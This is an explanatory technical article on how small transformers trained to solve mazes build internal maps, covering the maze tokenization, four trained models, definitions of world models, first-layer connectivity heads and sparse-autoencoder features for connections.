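# Causal world models in transformers trained to solve mazes

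## The maze task, the trained models and the idea of a world model

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, take in a sequence of tokens (symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and predict the next one. Since 2023, a small group of researchers has trained transformers on mazes instead of prose. They write each maze as a list of its open passages, add a start and a goal, and train the network to continue the sequence with the cells of the route. The network never receives a picture of the maze. The researchers then study whether it builds an internal map anyway, and whether it uses that map to find the route.

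Mazes are useful for studying world models because the experimenter knows the complete maze. Every passage is either open or shut, so researchers can compare a map recovered from inside the network with the true maze, passage by passage. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues add in *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* that small models are easier to analyse than large ones, and that solving a maze is a fair test of whether a model can plan.

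### From a grid to a list of tokens

A maze here is a square grid of cells. Two cells that share a side are neighbours. Any two neighbours have either a connection between them, meaning an open passage, or a wall, which is the absence of a connection.

*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) introduces maze-dataset, the Python library that generates the mazes. Of its several generators, randomized depth-first search matters most for these models. The algorithm starts in some cell, moves to a random unvisited neighbour, and opens the connection between the two. It repeats this until it reaches a cell with no unvisited neighbours, then backtracks to the most recent cell that still has one and continues from there until it has visited the whole grid. Each new cell adds exactly one connection, so a finished maze of N cells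 has N − 1 connections and no loops, which makes it a spanning tree. There is therefore exactly one route between any two cells that never doubles back, so the correct path is unambiguous.

The running example is a 3×3 maze, which is small enough to follow by hand. Each cell has a two-digit name giving its row and then its column, counting from zero.

```
00 -- 01 -- 02
       |     |
10    11    12
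 |           |
20 -- 21 -- 22
```

The eight connections are 00-01, 01-02, 02-12, 12-22, 22-21, 21-20, 20-10 and 01-11. A depth-first search starting in cell 10 produces this maze. It moves to 20, 21, 22, 12, 02, 01 and 00 in that order, opening a connection each time. Cell 00 has no unvisited neighbour, so the search backs up to 01, where 11 is still unvisited, and opens 01-11.

A 3×3 grid has 12 pairs of neighbouring cells, and the four pairs without a connection have walls between them: 00-10, 10-11, 11-12 and 11-21. The library stores the connections and walls as two grids of ones and zeros. A one in the first grid means that a connection leads down from that cell, and a one in the second means that a connection leads right.

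```
down      right
0 1 1     1 1 0
1 0 1     0 0 0
0 0 0     1 1 0
```

If a transformer has an internal map of the maze, this is the information the map has to contain.

To turn the maze into tokens, the library gives every cell a token of its own. It then writes the adjacency list, which names every connection in random order. A connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector symbol, the other cell and a semicolon. The semicolon is the separator token, and it matters a good deal later, because it is the place where the trained networks gather the information about each connection. One possible adjacency list for the example, with an arrow standing in for the connector, is:

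```
22 ↔ 12 ;   01 ↔ 11 ;   00 ↔ 01 ;   21 ↔ 20 ;
10 ↔ 20 ;   02 ↔ 01 ;   22 ↔ 21 ;   12 ↔ 02 ;
```

An adjacency list of eight connections, each four tokens long, has 32 tokens. The connections can appear in any order and either cell of a connection can come first, so the same maze has 8! × 2⁸ different adjacency lists, a little over ten million. A network can therefore hardly memorise mazes as strings, and has to handle the same connection at any position in the list and with its cells in either order.

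The origin and the target follow the adjacency list, each between a pair of markers. The path comes next, with one marker to open it and another to close it. The library draws the origin and the target at random from the cells of the maze and computes the shortest path between them with A*, a standard search algorithm. In the example, the origin is 00, the target is 10, and the path visits eight cells: 00, 01, 02, 12, 22, 21, 20, 10. The prompt, which ends with the marker that opens the path, is 41 tokens long, and the complete sequence is 50.

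The endpoints, 00 and 10, are deliberately adjacent cells with a wall between them. A model that ignored walls would step straight from one to the other, but the correct path goes almost all the way round the grid. The only fork on that path is at 01, where a wrong turn leads into the dead end at 11.

An acyclic n×n maze has n² − 1 connections and an adjacency list of 4(n² − 1) tokens. A 6×6 maze, the size used for most of the reported results, has 35 connections and an adjacency list of 140 tokens. The grid has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, so walls separate the other 25 pairs. If the marker that opens the list is at position 0, the separator tokens are at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 140. The adjacency list has 96 tokens for a 5×5 maze and 192 for a 7×7 maze.

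To the untrained network, the token for cell 00 is no more related to the token for 01 than to the one for 22, so the network can only learn which cells are near each other from the training sequences. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) compared the vectors that their trained models assign to the cell tokens and found that, over short distances, cells close together on the grid also have vectors close together. These vectors are the same for every maze, so they cannot record which passages are open in a particular maze.

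The library can also forbid forks, which leaves a single corridor, or add loops by percolation, which opens each possible connection with a fixed probability after the depth-first search has opened its own. A maze with loops may have two equally short paths, so a score that counts matches with the stored path can understate how well a model did. *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the library, describes a later version with more than 5.8 million ways of writing a maze as tokens, added because transformers can be quite sensitive to the exact format of their input. The results on maze models come from essentially one format, so it is an open question how much of the internal machinery would survive a change of format.

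### What the network does with the list

The researchers train the network on whole sequences, each containing a maze and its route. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Much of the adjacency list is unpredictable because its connections are in shuffled order, but the maze determines every token in the path. To test a trained network, the researchers give it only the prompt, append its most probable next token to the sequence and run it again, repeating this until it produces the marker that ends the path.

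The network keeps one vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each vector starts as the learned vector for its token. Each layer reads these vectors, computes an update and adds it back in. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into next-token probabilities. Anything the network computes about the maze has to pass through these vectors, so researchers look there for a map of the maze.

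Each layer has several attention heads, which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key determines how much weight that key's position gets, and the head adds a weighted mixture of information from these positions to the current residual stream. For example, a head at a separator token can fetch the identities of the two cells just before it. Each layer also has a small feed-forward network, called an MLP, that processes each position separately.

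Because attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, a separator token in the middle of the adjacency list can hold information only about the connections listed so far. The marker that opens the path is the last token of the prompt, so the heads there can use information about the entire maze and both endpoints.

Attention as described so far ignores the order of tokens, so the network needs a positional encoding. With learned positional encodings, the network adds a trained vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. With rotary encodings, it rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n depends only on the tokens and the distance m − n.

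In an adjacency list, the two cells of a connection always come one and three places before their separator token, wherever the connection falls in the list. A network with rotary position embeddings can represent these two offsets the same way throughout the list. A network with a table of position vectors has to learn suitable vectors for positions 4, 8, 12 and so on separately, and it learns nothing about positions beyond the longest training sequence.

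### Hallway, Jirpy, Stan and Terry

Most of the evidence comes from four trained models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues introduced the first two, Hallway and Jirpy, in their 2023 study. Hallway was trained on three million mazes without forks, where it only had to follow a corridor in the right direction. Jirpy was trained on five million sparsely connected mazes of varying size with many forks. Jirpy's training loss counted only errors on the path tokens, while Hallway's counted errors on the full sequence, including the shuffled list.

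The main text of the 2023 study gives Hallway about 1.2 million parameters and Jirpy about 9.6 million, but the appendix swaps the two figures. The main text is right, because the models' architecture implies similar counts. In a standard transformer of this type, a layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights, a third of them in the attention heads and the rest in the MLP. This gives 1.18 million weights for Hallway, which has width 128 and 6 layers, and 9.44 million for Jirpy, which has width 256 and 12 layers.

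Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained the other two networks in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They ran a large sweep over architectures and picked the best network with learned positional encodings, named Stan, and the best with rotary ones, named Terry. Both have width 512 and 6 layers, with 8 heads per layer in Stan and 4 in Terry. The training mazes were acyclic and included fully connected 5×5 mazes and 6×6 mazes in which only part of the grid is reachable. The researchers embedded both kinds in a 7×7 grid so that the networks would see all 49 cell tokens in training, and a full 7×7 maze would be new to them but contain no new cell tokens. Stan has 262,144 more parameters than Terry, which is exactly the size of Stan's 512 × 512 table of positional encodings.

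| Model | Positional encoding | Width × layers | Parameters | Training mazes | Paths fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | learned | 128 × 6 | about 1.2 million | no forks | 24.2% |
| Jirpy | learned | 256 × 12 | about 9.6 million | forks, sparse, varied sizes | 82.4% |
| Stan | learned | 512 × 6 | 19,225,660 | full 5×5 and sparse 6×6 | 96.6% |
| Terry | rotary | 512 × 6 | 18,963,516 | full 5×5 and sparse 6×6 | 94.3% |

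Hallway and Jirpy were scored on 256 new 6×6 mazes made by depth-first search, and a path counted only if every cell in it was right. Jirpy's 82.4% therefore means 211 correct paths, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Stan and Terry were scored in a separate evaluation of maze-solving accuracy, so comparisons between the two pairs are rough, but the later models are clearly better.

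Hallway was not trained on mazes with forks, so its low score is less damning than it looks. But even on 6×6 mazes without forks, it got only 38.3% of paths exactly right. On mazes with forks, it did better on larger mazes than on small ones, scoring 36.7% at 7×7. Its developers tentatively suggest that this is because the short prompts of 6×6 mazes were unfamiliar to it.

How Jirpy and Hallway fail is more informative than how often they fail. Ivanitskiy and colleagues counted a path as valid if it never passes through a wall, even if it takes a wrong turn and comes back, and separately counted the paths that end on the target cell. On the 6×6 mazes, 84.0% of Jirpy's paths were valid and 99.2% reached the target, compared with 37.5% and 94.5% for Hallway. Jirpy's path crossed a wall in 41 of the 256 mazes, and at least 39 of those paths still ended on the target. For Hallway, the counts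 were 160 and at least 146. Typically the path goes into a dead end or off the route, and the model then outputs the target as the next cell. In the 3×3 example, such a model might go from 00 to 01 to 11, reach a dead end and output 10.

Jirpy's errors tend to start early in the path. Given the origin, it chose the correct next cell in 86.7% of mazes. Given the correct path up to a randomly chosen later point, it predicted the next cell correctly 98.0% of the time. If these figures come from the same 256 mazes, 34 of its 45 failures began at the first step. This makes sense, because the network must have worked out the overall direction of the route to take the first step, while most later steps only continue along a corridor.

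On 7×7 mazes, Jirpy's share of exactly correct paths fell to 29.3%, below Hallway's. It reached the target in 98.4% of cases but respected the walls in only 29.7%. Jirpy's training mazes were dense only within 6×6 parts of the grid, so a filled 7×7 maze gave it an adjacency list a third longer than a full 6×6 one. Stan also fails on lists with more connections than its training mazes had. The Jirpy result shows that a model can encode where the target is and head for it reliably while failing to keep track of the walls, which counting only the targets reached would have missed.

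The paper on Stan and Terry, by Spies and colleagues, was a workshop paper at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, although it has the header of a conference paper. The conference's site lists it as a poster in the workshop "World Models: Understanding, Modelling and Scaling", and ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, also files it under the ICLR workshops. Workshop papers generally get a lighter review than papers in the main programme. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), the study of Hallway and Jirpy, was also a workshop paper, and its final version appeared in the proceedings of UniReps, a workshop at the 2023 NeurIPS conference.

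### When an internal map counts as a world model

People use "world model" for anything from vague common sense to an explicit simulator. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, define world models as structure-preserving representations of the state of the world that are causally efficacious, meaning that the network's output depends on them. Their definition was meant for language models and the situations that texts describe. Spies and colleagues applied it to mazes, but required a representation to preserve the environment's structure only as far as the task calls for it.

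The first condition rules out some ways of storing a maze, such as giving each maze an arbitrary serial number. The number would identify the maze, but no part of it would correspond to a particular connection, and two mazes that differ in one connection might have very different numbers. A structure-preserving representation of the 3×3 example has something like twelve separate entries, one for each pair of neighbouring cells, and changing one connection in the maze changes only the matching entry.

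The second condition is that editing an entry in the map changes the network's path accordingly. In the example, suppose we switch the entry for 00-10 from wall to connection and leave the prompt unchanged. If the network uses the map to find its path, it should now output two cells, 00 and 10, instead of eight. If it still outputs the eight-cell path, that entry did not guide it, even if the entry accurately matched the maze. This kind of experiment is called an intervention.

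Researchers usually read the map out of the network with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether 00-10 is open, from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry this information, but Millière and Buckner argue that this isn't enough to show that the network represents the map. If you threw block letters into a pond, a good enough apparatus could work out from the ripples which word they spelled, yet no one would conclude that the pond represents the word. In their account, which follows mainstream theories of representation, an activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can get the feature wrong. A probe provides evidence only for the first condition. The edit to 00-10 also bears on the other two, since after the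 edit the network in effect holds a false belief about that wall and acts on it.

The risk that a probe finds a map the model doesn't use is greater for mazes than for most subjects, because the prompt lists every connection. The information must therefore be somewhere in the residual stream at the start, whether or not any later layer uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes how a decodable map can go unused. If the map is in one part of the activations, Z₁, and all later computation reads only the other part, Z₂, a probe with access to both would easily find the map, but deleting it would change nothing. The paper adds that when activations have hundreds of dimensions, some linear functions of them will match some simple fact about the world by chance. In the 2023 study of Jirpy, probes recovered mazes well, and the decodable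 map improved during training at about the same time as performance did, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues regarded this as suggestive and incomplete evidence of a causal role.

Good behaviour is not enough to show that a system has a world model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking them up in a table of all move sequences, and Li and colleagues do not think it is useful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

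Li and colleagues' own definition is stricter and more exact than the one the maze researchers adopted. An observation process α turns a world W into input data X. The network computes an internal state Z from X by a function f₁, then its output Y from Z by a function f₂. A world model is a simplified version M of the world that can be computed in two ways with the same result: by a simple function of W, or by a simple function g of Z. In the maze case, W is the maze with its endpoints, α is the shuffling and tokenizing, Z is the residual stream after a chosen layer, g is a linear probe, and M is the pair of grids of ones and zeros. These requirements formalize successful probing, and Li and colleagues add further conditions meant to exclude trivial cases.

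A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could have read M straight from the input. The maze map meets this condition because the adjacency list, though it states the connections openly, is shuffled, and no linear readout of the raw tokens can recover the map from every ordering. Suppose a linear readout correctly decided, for every ordering of the list, whether 00-01 is open. Its average score over all orderings of a given maze would then also fall on the right side of the threshold. That average depends on the maze only through how often each cell occurs, which is the number of connections it has. Consider two mazes that each consist of one long corridor, 00-01-02-12-22-21-20-10-11 and 00-10-20-21-22-12-02-01-11. In both, 00 and 11 have one connection and all other cells have two, so the average scores are equal. Only the first contains 00-01, so the readout must be wrong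 about one of them. Recovering the map requires combining the two cells of each connection, which the attention heads and MLPs do in these networks. A linear readout of cell counts may still beat chance. Li and colleagues raise a separate difficulty, which is that the input and the internal state may differ vastly in dimension, so that a linear function on one has far more parameters than a linear function on the other and the comparison is uneven. When this matters, they suggest a control that sends the input through a random function into a space of the same size as the internal state and checks whether a probe can recover the map from there too.

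The next condition is that M must not be a trivial consequence of the output. They call a model that meets it "emergent", by which they don't mean that it appears suddenly during training. The maze map meets this condition fairly easily, because at any one step the network outputs only probabilities for the next cell, and these reveal at most something about the passages around the current position.

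The causal condition has a stronger and a weaker form. M is "causally complete" if it determines the network's whole output, so that someone who knows M does not need the internal state to predict it. A map of connections cannot be complete in this sense, because the next cell also depends on the target and the current cell. One would have to add both to M and then show that nothing else in the residual stream affects the output. M meets the weaker condition if it determines some aspect of the output that varies, such as whether the path goes through 00-10. This is roughly what an intervention on a single connection can test.

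Li and colleagues expect all of these equations to hold only approximately in real networks, and they treat an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains part of the behaviour, perhaps alongside cruder heuristics. They also allow for "local" world models, which hold only for some states of the world. Jirpy's errors are a reason to take both possibilities seriously. When it steps through a wall on a 7×7 maze, its internal map may be wrong about that wall, or the map may be right but the later layers may have relied on something else, such as the target's position. Accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they are the same in either case.

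## How first-layer attention heads gather each connection

In Stan and Terry, the map of the maze starts to form in the first layer, at the separator tokens. Spies and colleagues plotted where each first-layer head attends from a separator. Some heads, which they call connectivity heads, attend strongly to the token one place back, the token three places back, or both. These two tokens are the cells of the connection that the separator closes.

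The connection 00-01 is the third entry in the example list, so cell 00 is at position 9, the connector at 10, cell 01 at 11 and the semicolon separator at 12. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position 12 holds the learned vector for a semicolon and, in a model like Stan, the vector for position 12, but nothing about 00 or 01. One head then copies a transformed version of 00's vector into it from three places back, and another does the same with 01's vector from one place back, so the residual stream at position 12 now contains both ends of the connection.

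### The two halves of an attention head

If x_i is the residual stream at position i, a head computes the following, with all sums running over positions up to i:

```
score(i, j)  = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i, k))
output(i)    = Σ_j weight(i, j) · W_O W_V x_j
```

The four W's are trained matrices and d is the length of the head's query vectors. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. Their product, W_OV, is a fixed matrix, so a head transforms a cell's vector in the same way wherever the cell occurs in the list, and the attention weight only scales the result. The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which for any fixed input does little more than rescale the vectors, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain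 in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

First-layer heads are the easiest to study this way because no earlier layer has changed their inputs. In Stan, x_j is the token vector plus the position vector, so the score between a separator and an earlier token is a sum of four products: token query with token key, position query with position key, and two mixed terms. Spies and colleagues calculated the first two products from Stan's weights, and together these account for most of what the attention plots show.

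### How Stan divides the grid

Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads are connectivity heads: L0H3, L0H5 and L0H7 (layer 0, heads 3, 5 and 7, counting from zero). The other five show no similar pattern.

For L0H3, the position products form a roughly diagonal band of high values on every fourth row, and separators occupy every fourth position. This band probably directs attention to the tokens one and three places back.

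The token products explain which of the two cells a head attends to. A cell is even if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, and odd otherwise, so even and odd cells alternate like the colours of a chessboard. The semicolon's query gives higher scores to the keys of even cells in L0H3, and to the keys of odd cells in L0H5 and L0H7.

Suppose Stan processes the example list. At position 12, the position products single out positions 9 and 11. Cell 00 is even and 01 is odd, so L0H3 attends three places back and L0H7 one place back. The previous entry is 01 ↔ 11, with its separator at position 8. Here the even cell comes second, so L0H3 attends one place back and L0H7 three. In the attention plots, the two heads swap distances in this way along the list. L0H5 is less regular, often splitting its attention between the two cells and sometimes taking over from L0H7.

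A single step changes either the row or the column by one, so every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. Two heads with opposite preferences therefore always cover both cells, whichever is listed first. Each head can also put nearly all its weight on one cell, whereas a head covering both would have to split its weight. It is unknown whether training produced the chessboard division for these reasons.

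The OV circuits follow the same division. Spies and colleagues multiplied each cell's token vector by a head's W_OV and plotted the length of the result on the grid. L0H3 writes long vectors for even cells, while L0H5 and L0H7 write them mainly for odd cells. So if L0H3 gives some weight to an odd cell, it adds little to the separator. The lengths do not show whether a head writes recognisably different vectors for different cells, because that depends on the vectors' directions.

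### The head-built connection feature

From these parts, Spies and colleagues predicted the vector that the heads should write for each connection:

```
feature(connection) = Σ_h Σ_c  a(h, c) · W_OV(h) · t(c)
```

Here h runs over the three connectivity heads and c over the two cells of the connection. t(c) is the token vector of cell c, and a(h, c) is the attention that head h gives to that cell from the separator, averaged over 100 examples. For 00-01 the sum has six terms. In the ideal case, where L0H3 attends only to 00, L0H7 attends only to 01, and L0H5 contributes nothing, it reduces to L0H3's version of 00 plus L0H7's version of 01. The formula omits the other five heads, the first layer's MLP, and the position vectors that the connectivity heads also copy. Even so, in Stan the resulting vectors agree well with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds independently.

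A sum of two cell vectors is enough to identify the connection at a single separator, as long as the vectors the heads write for different cells are linearly independent. For example, a linear readout can add one point if 00 is present and one if 01 is present. The connection 00-01 then scores two, connections that share just one of these cells, such as 01-11, score one, and the rest score zero, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out 00-01 exactly.

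### The shift after position 100

Stan's connectivity heads attend one and three places back up to position 100, and five and seven places back after that. The separator at position 104 ends the connection whose cells are at 101 and 103, but the heads there attend to 99 and 97, the cells of the previous connection. So late in a long list, each separator gathers the connection before its own. If this holds for all later separators, none of them gathers the last connection in the list, and the model would need another token to use that connection.

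Spies and colleagues give no reason for the shift. One possible cause is the learned position table. The adjacency list of a full 5×5 maze ends at position 96, so in training only the sparse 6×6 mazes with more than 24 connections could have separators beyond that point. Stan would have had fewer examples from which to learn good vectors for those positions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would not explain the exact distance of the shift.

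Terry's rotary encoding makes such a shift unlikely, because the score between two first-layer tokens depends only on what they are and how far apart they are. In the example maze plotted by Spies and colleagues, at least one of Terry's heads attends strongly to each of the two cells at every separator. All four of Terry's first-layer heads take part, but their individual roles are harder to identify than those of Stan's heads. The lengths of their OV outputs suggest that each head specialises in even or odd cells only within certain regions of the grid.

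### The same step in other path-finding models

Transformers trained on other graph problems also gather the two ends of an edge. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a chosen leaf. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, like a maze's adjacency list, but each edge is just a pair of tokens with no separator. The first-layer head copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second. A linear probe at the second node's position identified the edge with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the first node's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the model cannot attend to later tokens.

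The tree model combines each edge at its second node, the earliest possible position, so it only needs to move the first node there. The maze models combine each connection one token later, at the separator, although attention at the second cell could already reach both cells. The separator starts with information about neither cell, so Stan's heads have to move both.

Models don't always finish gathering connections in the first layer. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, trained five-layer models on graph problems and traced which internal components contributed to each prediction. The models merged many of the relevant edges in layers 1 and 2 on sparser graphs, but relied more on layer 3 on denser graphs. The researchers measured how many of the traced tokens are relevant to the prediction, which is weaker evidence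 for a specific gathering mechanism than the probes on the tree model.

### A map over many tokens and a map in one

After Stan's first layer, the map is spread over the adjacency list, with one connection at each separator. Because the list is shuffled, 00-01 can be at any separator. Walls are not stored anywhere, so to detect that there is no passage between 00 and 10, a later layer would have to check that no separator holds 00-10.

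In Jirpy, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a different kind of map. They trained a separate linear probe for each cell, direction and layer on the residual stream of the marker that opens the path. From this one vector, the probes could reconstruct most of the maze, including walls, and they were most accurate at layer 2. Some of that accuracy is trivial, because the outer walls are always there and a probe for one of them is always right. Among the models in their wider set that had high accuracy and a clearly decodable map, the map was also clearest at layer 2 in four out of five, and at layer 3 in the rest.

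The second layer could not recover the map by simply adding up, at the path marker, the features that first-layer heads build at the separators. Each of these features is a sum of one vector per cell, so their total over all the separators only counts how many connections each cell has, and two different mazes can have the same counts. No linear readout of the raw tokens can recover the map for the same reason.

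Some nonlinear step has to combine the two cells of each connection before a head adds the connections together. For example, a neuron in the first layer's MLP could activate only when a separator holds both 00 and 01, and write a vector that represents only that pair. A second-layer head could then add these vectors at the path marker, and the sum would still preserve which cells are connected. This would fit the layer where Jirpy's probes work best, but it remains a conjecture.

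No published experiment appears to link the two maps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed only the path marker, and Spies and colleagues studied the separators in different models. A direct test would be to change the vector at one separator and check whether this changes the output of a probe on the same model's path marker.

### What attention and weights can establish

The weights of a first-layer head are unusually strong evidence of what the head does, because they determine what it would write for any pair of cells. They don't show whether later components use its output.

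Attention patterns are weaker evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers changed attention weights drastically and got the same predictions. In other experiments it covers, heads that attended strongly to adjacent tokens were among the least important when researchers removed them. Connectivity heads also attend strongly over short, fixed distances, so their attention pattern doesn't prove that they matter. Removing a single head can also understate its importance. If L0H5 can fill in for L0H7, removing L0H7 alone may do little damage even though the model depends on the function they share.

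In one intervention on the heads, Spies and colleagues replaced a head's output at a separator with its average over 500 examples without the connection in question. The matching sparse-autoencoder features changed, which shows that the heads help to produce them. Spies and colleagues report the effect on the features but not on the path. They also scaled the results separately for each head, so the figures can't show which head contributes most.

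Barez and colleagues set out three tests for a causal claim about part of a network. Necessity is the share of performance lost when researchers replace that part's activations with reference values. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they replace everything else. Specificity is how far the damage from replacing the part is limited to the behaviour being studied. For Stan's three heads, a necessity test would replace their outputs at the separators and count how many paths the model gets wrong.

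Such a test is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*) tested the common practice of setting one head's output to zero, using the language model GPT-2 small. One natural implementation removes a slice of the layer's output after the heads have been mixed together. Its ranking of heads was almost unrelated to the correct one (correlation 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Huang also found that accuracy can miss a head's effect when a model gets nearly everything right, because removing the head can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Since Stan solves nearly all of its mazes, the probability it gives the correct next cell would be a better measure than the number of correct paths.

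Huang compares the heads under test with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Stan has only five uninvolved first-layer heads, which allow ten possible trios for comparison. By chance alone, removing the connectivity heads would do more damage than removing any of these trios one time in eleven, so a convincing test would need further controls. Terry has no uninvolved heads in its first layer.

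## Sparse-autoencoder features that stand for connections

The weights of Stan's connectivity heads predict a vector for each connection, but the prediction leaves out the rest of the first layer's computation. To find out what the separators hold after the whole layer has run, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream at that point. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions without labels, so its training doesn't refer to cells or connections. The dictionaries for both Stan and Terry contained features for individual connections.

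### How an SAE takes a vector apart

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Under this hypothesis, a network whose vectors have n dimensions can encode far more than n concepts, each as its own direction, as long as only a few are present in any one input. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere slightly, and a single coordinate usually responds to several unrelated things.

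The maze models seem not to need this, since their residual stream has 512 dimensions and a 7×7 grid has only 84 possible connections. But the heads build each connection's vector from its cells. In the ideal case, it is the sum of a vector for the even cell and a vector for the odd cell, so in the 3×3 example all 12 possible connections are built from nine cell vectors. The connection vectors are therefore not linearly independent. For example, 00-01 plus 10-11 equals 00-10 plus 01-11, because both pairs contain the same four cells. The 12 vectors span only eight dimensions. The connections can still be told apart because each separator gathers only one.

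The standard SAE, in the form that Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe, is:

```
f    = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )
x̂    = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i
```

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The encoder turns x into a long list f of feature activations, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up feature directions and a constant offset, b_dec. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and f_i is the amount of it to add. The loss penalises bad reconstructions and the sum of the activations, and λ sets the balance between them. The sum stands in for the number of active features, called L0, which gradient descent can't minimise directly. Each decoder direction must have length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions.

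In the 3×3 example, the encoder can detect the connection 00-01 as a linear readout could, by giving one point for each of the cells 00 and 01. It uses a bias of −1 in place of the readout's threshold.

The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns. Suppose a separator holds the sum of two perpendicular cell vectors of length one. An SAE with one feature per cell needs two activations of 1, which sum to 2. An SAE with one feature for the pair needs a single activation of √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the vector just as well. If the dictionary is large enough, training will therefore favor connection features even if the transformer only stores two cells side by side. So a dictionary full of connection features doesn't show whether later layers treat a connection as a unit.

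### The settings and what they produced

Spies and colleagues placed the SAEs after the first layer's attention heads and MLP. They used a dictionary of 2,048 entries, four times the dimension of the residual stream, and set λ to 0.01. They trained for about a million steps with a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They had chosen these settings in a sweep on layers 2 to 4 of Terry, where the trends were similar across layers.

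A feature that never activates gets no gradient from the loss above, so it stays dead and its place in the dictionary is wasted. To revive dead features, Spies and colleagues used ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). It runs the autoencoder a second time with only the dead features, using an exponential in place of ReLU so that each produces some output. It scales this output to half the length of the normal reconstruction error and adds a loss term for the difference between the scaled output and that error. This pushes dead features towards whatever the live ones have missed. A month later, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. In the maze SAEs, ghost gradients affect how much of the dictionary gets used, not what a given feature means.

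| | Terry | Stan |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per vector (L0) | 20.9 | 28.4 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 10.7 | 9.53 |
| Residual reconstruction error | 0.000287 | 0.000635 |
| Token error, original activations | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| Token error, SAE output patched in | 8.18 | 6.35 |
| Token error, zeros patched in | 8.52 | 8.61 |

A penalty on the sum of activations makes an SAE underestimate them, an effect known as shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a feature with a true activation of 1, which an SAE with λ = 1 reconstructs as 1/2. The shortfall in this example is λ/2, which would be about 0.005 for the maze SAEs if they used the loss exactly as written above. That is negligible next to the peak activations of 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan that Spies and colleagues show for one connection.

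Each vector has to represent only one connection, which takes one feature in Terry and two in Stan, so most of the 21 or 28 active features must represent something else. The active features are also mostly weak, with an average activation of about 0.5 in Terry and 0.3 in Stan. The connection features are sparse, as an SAE requires. Each full 6×6 maze has 35 of the 60 possible connections open, so a given connection is open in more than half of these mazes, but its feature should be active at only one of the 35 separators.

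### How much the reconstruction check can detect

To test whether the SAEs had missed anything, Spies and colleagues replaced the residual stream after the first layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it. The token error stayed the same to two decimal places in both models. They take this as evidence that the SAEs encode all the relevant information.

In Terry, at least, the token error can rise very little even when the model cannot solve the maze. Zeroing the vectors raised it by only 0.34, or 4%. Spies and colleagues probably zeroed them at every position, in which case Terry's later layers received no information about the maze and could not have solved it. In Stan, zeroing the vectors raised the error by 2.26.

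Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure called loss recovered, which puts an SAE on a scale from 0% (no better than zeros) to 100% (no worse than the original activations):

```
loss recovered = 1 − (error with SAE − original error) / (error with zeros − original error)
```

The original and patched errors could differ by up to 0.01 before rounding. Even then, loss recovered would be at least 97% for Terry and 99.5% for Stan, which looks excellent.

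But the absolute values are odd. The parameter counts of both models fit a vocabulary of 60 tokens, 49 of them cells, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a cross-entropy of ln 60, or 4.09. If the token error is ordinary cross-entropy, which Spies and colleagues do not specify, then two models that solve about 95% of their mazes do much worse than uniform guessing. This may be because the average includes the shuffled adjacency list and training never rewarded the models for predicting it. Their outputs at the list positions would then be arbitrary, and could be confidently wrong. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained Jirpy this way, only on the path tokens.

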